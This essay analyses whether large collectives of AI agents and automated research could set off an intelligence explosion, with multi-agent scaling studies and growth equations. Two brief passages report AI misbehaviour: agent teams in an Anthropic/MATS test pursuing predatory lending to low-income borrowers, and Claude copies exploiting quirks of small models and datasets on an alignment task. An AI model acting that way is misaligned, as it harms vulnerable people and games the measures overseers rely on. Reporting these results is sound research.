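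One of their examples doesn't fit this pattern well. They point out that intelligence in primates rose with the size of the social group and not with the difficulty of the habitat. But the research behind this claim, known as the social brain hypothesis, links larger groups to larger individual brains. That is more consistent with brains and culture multiplying each other's effects than with culture alone explaining the rise in intelligence.

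Language models are the latest stage in this history. They learn from the accumulated record of people explaining things and arguing with one another, and Evans and colleagues describe every parameter of a model as "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". This is a good description of pre-training, but it fits less well when a model then learns from its own attempts at problems, and it doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero at all.

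Evans and colleagues expect future intelligence to grow like a city, through people and AI agents who work together in shifting combinations, such as one person directing many agents or one agent serving many people. This comparison, like Hanson's comparison of a mind to New York, explains why ability might come from many specialised parts. It doesn't show how fast intelligence will grow, since some cities have grown over many centuries and others within decades.

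### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment which suggests that even a single model reasons like a group, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Two of them were on the team, which studied the text that "reasoning models" write while they work towards an answer. The team gave 8,262 problems to two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several ordinary language models. Another AI system then counted how often the text contained questions with answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations.

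DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions much more often than its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, and changed perspective more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for text length. In one chemistry problem, it stopped to correct itself about which molecule was involved, while DeepSeek-V3 went straight on to a wrong answer.

To test whether the conversational style helps, Kim and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity in a smaller model that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They then altered the strength of this pattern while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For instance, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the pattern raised the model's accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

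They also trained another small model on these puzzles. As it improved, it began to question and contradict itself more, even though they rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Models first trained on dialogues learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. In one pair of models, accuracy after 40 training steps was about 38% with dialogues and 28% with monologues.

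This is good evidence that a model reasons better when it checks its work and tries alternatives. It is less clear evidence of a society at work. The AI judge counted remarks like "wait, that can't be right" as conflicts of perspective, but a person may say the same thing while checking her own arithmetic. Kim and colleagues tested the judge on human debates with two to eight participants, and it estimated the number of speakers well. That test doesn't show how many speakers it would find in one self-critical person's notes. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model verify its results far more often, which may explain some of the improvement. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

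Evans and colleagues are less cautious. They write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. But the experiments that could establish a cause used models with at most 8 billion parameters, mostly on number puzzles. For models as large as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, the evidence is only correlational.

The finding also fits the brain in a jar better than Evans and colleagues suggest. All the voices come from one set of weights, and the model produces them without contact with anyone else. If disagreement among these voices is useful, a single mind can get one of the benefits of a group. It can't get all of them this way, because every voice draws on the same information, while the members of a real group have seen different things.

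Discussion doesn't guarantee a good answer either. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports an experiment with a logic puzzle about cards. When the experimenters changed the puzzle so that memorising the usual answer no longer helped, models in reasoning mode still tended to agree, but mostly on the wrong cards.

### Must collective growth be slow, or include people?

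Even if every large gain in human ability so far has come from collectives, the next one need not be slow. The cultural ratchet has moved at the pace of human lives because scientists need years of education and share their ideas through speech and writing. Henrich's formula gives the gain per generation, however long a generation lasts. If AI systems passed on what they had learned every three months instead of every 25 years, the same gain per generation would accumulate 100 times as fast.

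Human groups need many members partly because learners lose so much when they copy others. Developers can duplicate software exactly, so even a small AI project can retain what it has learned. But exact copying would also remove the lucky variations that produce improvement in Henrich's model, so the project would have to replace them with deliberate research.

The formula does not require the learners in the collective to be human. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) argues that reasoning does not appear to be uniquely biological, and that a large enough group of ordinary agents could in theory match a single "super-agent" with perfect knowledge. If that is right, a sufficiently capable single agent could also match a group.

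Evans and colleagues expect any future explosion to begin with eight billion people interacting with AI agents, and insist that people will remain involved. People supplied the text that today's models learned from, and they still set many of the problems. But those who start a collective don't necessarily remain important to it. Human civilisation grew out of the social life of earlier primates, but the other living primates contribute nothing to its science.

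The history of human groups suggests that an AI working without people would need substitutes for specialists, members with different experiences, and colleagues who notice one another's mistakes. A large population of AI systems might provide these itself. But Henrich's model depends on learners who differ from one another, and copies of the same AI start out identical.

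## Can many copies of an AI stand in for a civilisation?

Even if groups have done most of the world's thinking so far, a future group could consist of programs. A company with one AI system that can do AI research can run many copies of it, and the copies can divide the work and read one another's results. Together, the copies in a data centre might rival a civilisation, which Chollet thought no single mind could do.

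### How many researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of such a population for OpenAI. A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough hardware to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The number of researchers is then:

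10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million

Leading AI companies now employ thousands of people. A day's work might take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

The most important assumption is that a system with expert ability would need about as much computing to run as today's systems. The 5 × 10⁵ tokens are what models wrote in a working day, regardless of quality. If an expert-level system needed ten times as many tokens, and each token took ten times as much computing, the same hardware would support only 200,000 researchers. The calculation also assumes that none of the hardware is serving OpenAI's customers. But models keep getting cheaper to run, and Chan and colleagues think that after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce 100-fold within months or years.

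Even if the estimate is far too high, a company could therefore still have many more AI researchers than human ones. It is much less clear how much work the AI researchers would get done.

### What do copies lack?

A society has members who make different mistakes. Suppose 101 researchers vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one researcher alone.

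Copies of a model make partly independent errors, because chance affects what each one writes. But even a modest correlation between their errors limits the benefit of adding more copies. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the average of a million agents' estimates is no more accurate than the average of ten independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to predict from a small trial how many agents in a team contribute independent evidence. Depending on the team, that number either keeps growing as agents join or reaches a limit.

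Mixing different kinds of agent helps. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones across seven benchmarks. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell remarks that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. He calls the similarity of today's copies a severe limitation, but expects further training to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because networks are easier to alter than brains.

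A developer can supply specialists by giving each copy a different role, but getting the group to use them well is harder. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams of agents did worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. The teams tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

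The same article covers a more favourable result from Anthropic and the research programme MATS. On 12 simulated business and software tasks, teams with divided roles always beat a single agent at the commercial goal but always behaved less ethically. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from new loans. The single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, which it identified as predatory lending, and scored 0.1 out of 1 for business. The team aimed its loans at people in low-income areas and scored 0.8. In this case at least, the team did better largely because it did something the single agent was unwilling to do, which isn't a sign of greater ability.

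People in a society have also seen different parts of the world. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard studied this with a game in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to identify the country. According to Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, groups of 16 did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, while larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed one another's guesses.

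In AI research, copies can gain separate experience by running different experiments. *Tre agenti Claude sullo stesso codice* (Bai, 2026) reports an Anthropic test that shows how useful pooling findings can be. Forty-five agents that each had a virtual computer and shared a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 open-source projects, while identical agents working separately found 21. But other groups, given twelve hours to build a text-based game, delivered unusable versions. The parts of a game have to work together, whereas a security flaw is useful whatever the other agents find.

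### Why some research cannot be split up

Trammell thinks economists' models of automated research have left out a difference between research and manufacturing. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one algorithm. Adding researchers therefore helps only to the extent that they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

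Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find a possible improvement, put it in place and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator would let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that the tools available at any moment limit how much research effort a project can use.

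AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs at once without making each run shorter. Ten two-week experiments that must be done one after another take 20 weeks, however many researchers there are. A larger staff might design better experiments and so need fewer of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing and analysing them.

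The Decoder's *More AI agents isn't always better, new Google and MIT study finds* describes 180 controlled experiments in which researchers found a similar contrast. The researchers gave single agents and teams the same prompts, tools and token budgets. In financial analysis, where agents could examine sales, costs and market data separately, teams with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. In the game Minecraft, where making each object changes the materials left for the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

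Trammell distinguishes three possible futures. If the tools for dividing research improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual forecasts of an explosion hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

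He doesn't know which of these will happen, though he thinks automated research will probably still produce a technological explosion. A shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger constraint. Copies of an AI are also easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. But that would be a one-time gain, and a fast-growing population might soon use it up. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making a small language model quicker to train, and watching for when new agents mostly duplicate work.

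### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The most impressive result from a group of agents so far did not include a comparison of this kind. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September 2026 an OpenAI system proved that it can. If a smooth force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

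OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how staff asked some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used a coding tool to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started.

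The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 5 × 10⁵ tokens a day, that is 260,000 days of research, or roughly a thousand working years, done in less than four days. If 10,000 agents were active throughout, each sent about three messages an hour. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

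The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. He objected that OpenAI had begun after hearing rumours of their work and had used the same rare approach, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release.

Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, said in interviews quoted in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* that he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent" and that most of it belonged to a very powerful model. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents. A thousand might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not run that comparison because it would cost so much. OpenAI also switched the agents to an improved version of the model partway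 through, which makes it even harder to tell how much the number of agents contributed.

### Speed or ability?

In October 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam reviewed the experiments on groups of agents and concluded that extra agents mainly add speed. They help a group get through many problems sooner, but do much less to help it solve harder ones. He contrasts this with the figures behind forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues' model implies that doubling the research workforce makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, if the software is otherwise the same. That figure comes from years in which compute was also growing quickly, and Chan and colleagues warn that this may have inflated estimates of the returns to research.

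Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates a much smaller benefit for groups of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. His figures for lambda, the measure of returns to research labour, imply that doubling the number of agents makes the work go 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, about the same as for human teams. The table shows what happens when a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, assuming each doubling has the same effect.

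| Effect of each doubling on the pace of research | Effect of 10,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|
| 2.6 times as fast (Chan and colleagues) | about 400,000 times as fast |
| 1.6 times as fast (Ord's higher figure) | about 630 times as fast |
| 1.4 times as fast (Ord's lower figure) | 100 times as fast |
| 1.07 times as fast (Naam's example of steeply diminishing returns) | 2.5 times as fast |

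Even Ord's lower figure would make research 100 times as fast at first. But if ideas get harder to find as quickly as Chan and colleagues' averages suggest, the speed-up would not sustain itself under either of his figures. Each improvement would add too little research to make up for the growing difficulty, and progress would slow down again. The figures in the table also come from groups far smaller than 20 million, and Trammell argues that the effect of a doubling need not stay constant. Naam believes the evidence from larger teams points to a weaker effect than any row of the table shows, with each tenfold increase in agents adding the same small gain or a shrinking one.

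Anthropic's tests of its Claude Opus 5.5 model fit his view well. Understanding AI reports that the biggest improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A group of 100 was far ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 and 30 caught up with more time.

Teams of agents may be no better than a single agent given the same resources. Stanford researchers compared one agent with five kinds of team at equal compute, using four models and two tests of multi-step reasoning (The Decoder, *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*). The single agent nearly always did at least as well. Teams lost information each time one agent handed work to another. They did better when the researchers had badly corrupted the text, because dividing it up helped them find the relevant parts.

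Adding agents can even reduce accuracy. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that when copies of one 70-billion-parameter model worked together on abstract algebra and formal logic, accuracy fell by about 27% as the team grew from one to eight. The number of tokens rose with the square of the number of agents, as one would expect if every agent reads every other agent's work. In each round, 10 agents would then have 90 messages to read, and 100 agents would have 9,900. In earlier experiments collected in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), performance often peaked at three to five agents. Simple voting brought modest gains up to 40 agents, and one system with more than a thousand agents improved only logarithmically as agents were added.

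These results are weaker evidence about AI research than they look. Most concern small teams answering questions with known answers, and test scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must eventually flatten. Many of the models also worked poorly together. Brown said that developers had trained earlier reasoning models to reason alone, and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. OpenAI now trains some models in groups.

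By contrast, a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents outscored individual agents on certain benchmarks, even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources. One task was finished only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress, and a good deal of AI research consists of such tasks.

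The distinction between speed and ability also matters less in AI research than in an exam. If a hundred agents find a better training method in a week instead of two months, the next model arrives sooner, and it may solve problems that no number of its predecessors could. Brown doesn't expect groups of agents to make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he hasn't ruled out a threefold speedup.

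### More researchers or better ones

*Does AI speed up research?* compares research to picking apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches may pick as many as a person, but a second robot of the same height will find those branches already bare. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find about a week's worth of expert improvements to leading algorithms, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth.

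A group of copies can still beat people at a suitable problem. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a shared forum and asked them to find ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability, two human researchers had scored 0.23 in seven days. The copies scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But their best method brought no statistically significant improvement to one of Anthropic's own production models. The copies had tended to exploit quirks of the small models and datasets they worked with, and copies with the same habits are unlikely to correct one another.

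The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more optimistic about what persistence can achieve. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI already excels, where many easy discoveries remain for anyone patient enough to look. If he is right, a large population of today's models could make many discoveries before the easy ones ran out. Naam expects self-sustaining progress to need new concepts, and doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would keep producing them.

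Quality matters even more if there are some research tasks that AI can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research that people and an unlimited number of AI workers could do together, measured in human researchers:

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of people, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. σ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others. Suppose L is 2,000 and σ is 0.5. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, unlimited copies and the 2,000 people can together do the work of at most 200,000 researchers. To reach the 20 million in Chan and colleagues' estimate, AI would have to do 99% of the tasks. More copies can't raise that ceiling directly, but they may help to build a model that can do a larger share of the tasks.

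## When do research gains outrun diminishing returns?

Running more copies of an AI adds research effort, and so does making the AI better. AI progress speeds up only if this effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. Economists had an equation relating the two long before anyone tried to automate research, and most analyses of a software-driven intelligence explosion now use some version of it.

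### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that discoveries take more and more research effort comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. One of its examples is Moore's law, which Thorstad used against Bostrom. Each doubling of chip density now requires over eighteen times the research staff of the early 1970s, according to The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). Over about four decades, that increase means the industry had to double its research effort roughly every ten years to keep the same pace.

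Chan and colleagues name agriculture and drug development as other fields where research has diminishing returns. Chollet saw the same problem in science as a whole, which he thought needs ever more effort to keep making steady progress.

But discoveries in these fields did little to enlarge the research staff, whereas better AI software can directly enlarge an AI workforce. The equation shows how fast that workforce must grow for progress to accelerate.

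### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write it as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, which most studies measure by algorithmic efficiency. dA/dt is the rate at which A increases. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or automated. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality, which is A^(−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling them makes it improve only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed staff improves software half as fast, in percentage terms, each time the quality of the software doubles.

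With human researchers, E depends on hiring. If λ and β are both 1, a company that wants steady exponential progress has to double its staff for every doubling of software quality. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research. Chan and colleagues then assume that the workforce grows in proportion to the quality of the software:

E = k × A

Here k is a constant. Chan and colleagues give two justifications for the formula. If all software progress reduces the compute needed to run models, then software twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If all of it makes training more efficient, the company gets more capable researchers rather than more of them. The formula then holds only if doubling training efficiency raises the workforce's productivity as much as doubling its size would, which they call a potentially questionable assumption.

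Putting k × A in place of E gives a growth rate of:

c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. Each doubling of software quality now has two effects. The larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up with every doubling. If it is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

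Cunningham and colleagues express the same condition in terms of a 1% gain in efficiency. They add the direct effect of existing software on new discoveries, which is 1 − β in this notation, to the effect through AI researchers, which is λ under full automation. The sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues' 17-month example uses values of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which estimates them for three fields of AI. The central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives an r of about 1.39.

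With these values, each time software quality doubles, the larger workforce speeds progress up by a factor of 2.64 and the greater difficulty slows it by a factor of 2.01. Software then improves 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The first doubling takes 4.5 months in the example because software improvements alone have recently taken about that long to halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. The next doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months, and so on.

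For the pace to increase tenfold, software quality has to double about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, and add up the time:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. After it, the software is 512 times as good as at the start, by whatever measure A stands for.

The result is sensitive to r. The table keeps the first doubling at 4.5 months and sets β to 1.

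| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 123% | 8.9 years | never |
| 1.0 | 100% | 3.4 years | never |
| 1.2 | 87% | 25 months | 31 months |
| 1.4 | 76% | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 54% | 10 months | 9 months |

Whether growth accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. If both numbers are halved, to 0.70 and 0.505, r is still 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87% as long as the last, and the pace takes about 32 months to rise tenfold. Ord's higher figure for teams of agents is close to a λ of 0.70, so it is compatible with acceleration if β is low enough.

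Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually drop below 1, because computation has physical limits. Nobody knows how much software can improve before it gets near those limits. If r stayed at 1.39 for only five doublings, the acceleration would end after 14 months, with progress nearly four times as fast as at the start.

However, the example starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any sudden jump when a huge AI workforce first takes over. Suppose r is only 0.7, but automation immediately makes research ten times as fast. The first doubling then takes about two weeks, and each later one takes 23% longer than the last. The first five doublings, which would take nearly two years at the old pace, take less than four months. The pace falls back to its old level after about a year and a half. So although an r below 1 rules out a runaway, a large enough jump could still produce years of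 progress in months before the pace slowed.

### Where the estimates come from

If effort and software quality have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of effort. Chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, yet their r is far above 1. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. Progress in chips did not become explosive, because doubling the number of transistors did not double the number of chip researchers. The figure isn't directly comparable with those for AI because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's team counted all research spending, including equipment. Counting only labour would give a lower r.

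Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared it with estimates of how fast software had improved in each field. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

These estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the true value of r should lie between 1.07 and 3.21 with 90% probability. The equivalent ranges for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. If r were 0.38, progress would fade quickly, while at 2.71 each doubling could take less than a third as long as the one before. Even these ranges don't account for the possibility that papers are a poor measure of effort or that the equation is wrong.

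Counting papers is a poor way to measure research in at least one respect, because ideas move between fields. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. Ho and Whitfill note that this idea owes a great deal to work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would miss that work, but adding all computer vision papers would include many that never helped language models.

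Ho and Whitfill therefore also measured research input using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold. They estimated that compute accounted for about two-thirds of the research input, so the combined input grew a little more than threefold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold instead of well above it.

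This measure leaves out what OpenAI learned from universities and other companies. If outside research grew more slowly than OpenAI's own, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, then total effort also grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and the true r is higher. Their measure of progress is also crude, because they had only an average growth rate for software efficiency and had to assume it was constant, although growth may have sped up when reasoning models arrived.

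### Why growing compute may have inflated the estimates

All the estimates come from years in which AI companies were rapidly buying chips, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better software may have been possible only because compute was growing too. The transformer, for instance, brings large gains over older designs when developers train with a lot of compute, but relatively small gains with little compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and only 1.5-fold a year at small ones.

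An extreme case in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix shows why this matters. Suppose an improvement in algorithms works only if a company has enough compute to take advantage of it, so that capability is:

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute and min(A, T) means whichever of A and T is smaller. While compute keeps ahead of algorithms, capability is simply A × T, and someone looking at the record would conclude that better algorithms always help. Now fix T at 100. Improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving it from 100 to a million does nothing. An AI workforce could go on discovering excellent algorithms and get no benefit from them until its company bought more chips.

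Nobody thinks the real relationship is this abrupt, but r is fairly clearly lower in a software-driven explosion than the historical record suggests. Chan and colleagues expect this because the stock of hardware is roughly fixed.

A related problem is that research may need compute for experiments as well as labour, so adding only AI researchers increases just one of the two inputs. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where labour can partly replace compute and accounts for a third of the research input. Doubling labour alone then raises the total input by only about 26%, and the r that matters for a software-driven explosion falls to a third of the original estimate, from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. If labour can't replace compute beyond some point, progress without more chips eventually stalls however large r is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also makes easy substitution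 between labour and compute a condition for an explosion, but its two models give opposite answers on whether this condition holds.

Other errors could mean that the true r is higher than estimated. Most estimates leave out improvements after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning and better ways for models to use tools. Researchers might also find ways to learn more from small experiments. And the equation treats a better researcher as worth some number of ordinary ones. Chan and colleagues say that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius. If so, gains in ability would be worth more than the equation implies.

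However, the effect of ability on r is hard to predict. Ho and Whitfill observe that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world, which suggests that intelligence matters more than the number of copies. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so if intelligence is also what researchers are trying to increase, measuring progress by it would lower r.

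The equation itself has never been put to such a test. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their output grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Trammell tries to fix this in his work on dividing up research, though Ho and Whitfill note that his version is harder to estimate.

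The historical estimates make a software-driven explosion a serious possibility, but they don't show that it is likely. The estimates above 1 depend on using papers to measure research effort, and the correction for fixed compute is large enough to bring them below 1. That correction is a guess about how much progress clever researchers can make with fewer experiments.

### What AI adds to research today

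The condition that r exceeds 1 applies to progress after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

The first is the return to research, meaning how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% increase in research effort. They count researchers, experiments and the compute that runs AI assistants as effort. They set this return at 1 because efficiency, staff and chips have each been growing about threefold a year.

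The third quantity is how much efficiency gains improve a model's capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Historically, doubling training compute has added about 4.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that doubling efficiency does the same. In their units, the quantity is 6.5.

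Nobody has measured the second quantity, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to increase research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

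When efficiency triples in a year, models gain about seven points. If each point raises research effort by roughly 15%, those seven points nearly triple it, which is about what the company needs for efficiency to triple again the following year. If each point adds less, the company has to make up the difference with more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate how much each point has actually raised productivity. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, while 15% a point would have produced a more than ninefold gain.

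Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them, and faster engineers still have to wait just as long for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress isn't yet accelerating by itself.

### How 9% fits with an r above 1

Chan and colleagues' central estimate is compatible with this result, though it looks more optimistic. Their estimate describes a future in which AI does all the research and each doubling of efficiency doubles the research effort, while this result describes the present, when AI does only part of the research. Each point now raises research effort by 9%, so the 4.5 points that come with a doubling of efficiency raise it by a little less than half.

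Whether an increase of that size is enough depends on r. If r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, or the next doubling will take longer. If r is 1.39, it has to rise by only about 65%. Today's increase of a little less than half is too small in both cases. Full automation, as Chan and colleagues model it, would provide a 100% increase. That would speed up progress if r were 1.39, but only keep it steady if r were 1.

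Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee acceleration. Even with it, doubling efficiency might not double research effort, because the new AI researchers may have to share the same chips for their experiments.

The gap between 9% and 15% is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they cite one estimate of a tenfold increase, which covers the whole process of building a model. That would roughly double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort were growing sixfold a year instead of threefold, and efficiency were still only tripling, the threshold would be about 25%.

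An average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the gain per point changed. If the first eight points had made researchers a third more productive and the last eight had then tripled their productivity, the average gain would still be 9% per point, but the last eight would have averaged nearly 15% each. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

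Later evidence may point the same way. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until late 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, notes that some sceptics attribute the speed-up to even faster growth in spending on compute. If they are right, the faster progress isn't self-sustaining, because it would slow again once spending stopped growing.

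### Why some estimates are much lower

The feedback would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Naam argued in September 2026 that it would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong. But he expects AI to keep improving very quickly and to do more and more research without human help.

Part of the difference comes from what each counts as a contribution to research. Cunningham and colleagues base their 9% on engineers' reports of their own productivity, while Naam looks at what the extra AI work produced. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, his October follow-up, he points out that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, but experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each doubling of tokens led to roughly 7% more experiments.

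Counting experiments may understate the benefit, since the extra tokens could have gone into designing better experiments or analysing them more carefully. But a simple adjustment to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation gives an answer similar to Naam's. If Claude makes engineers four times as productive, and labour is a third of the research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's example, total research effort rises only about 1.6-fold. Over 16 points, that is about 3% a point. The threshold is 15%, so the feedback would have to be about five times as strong to reach it.

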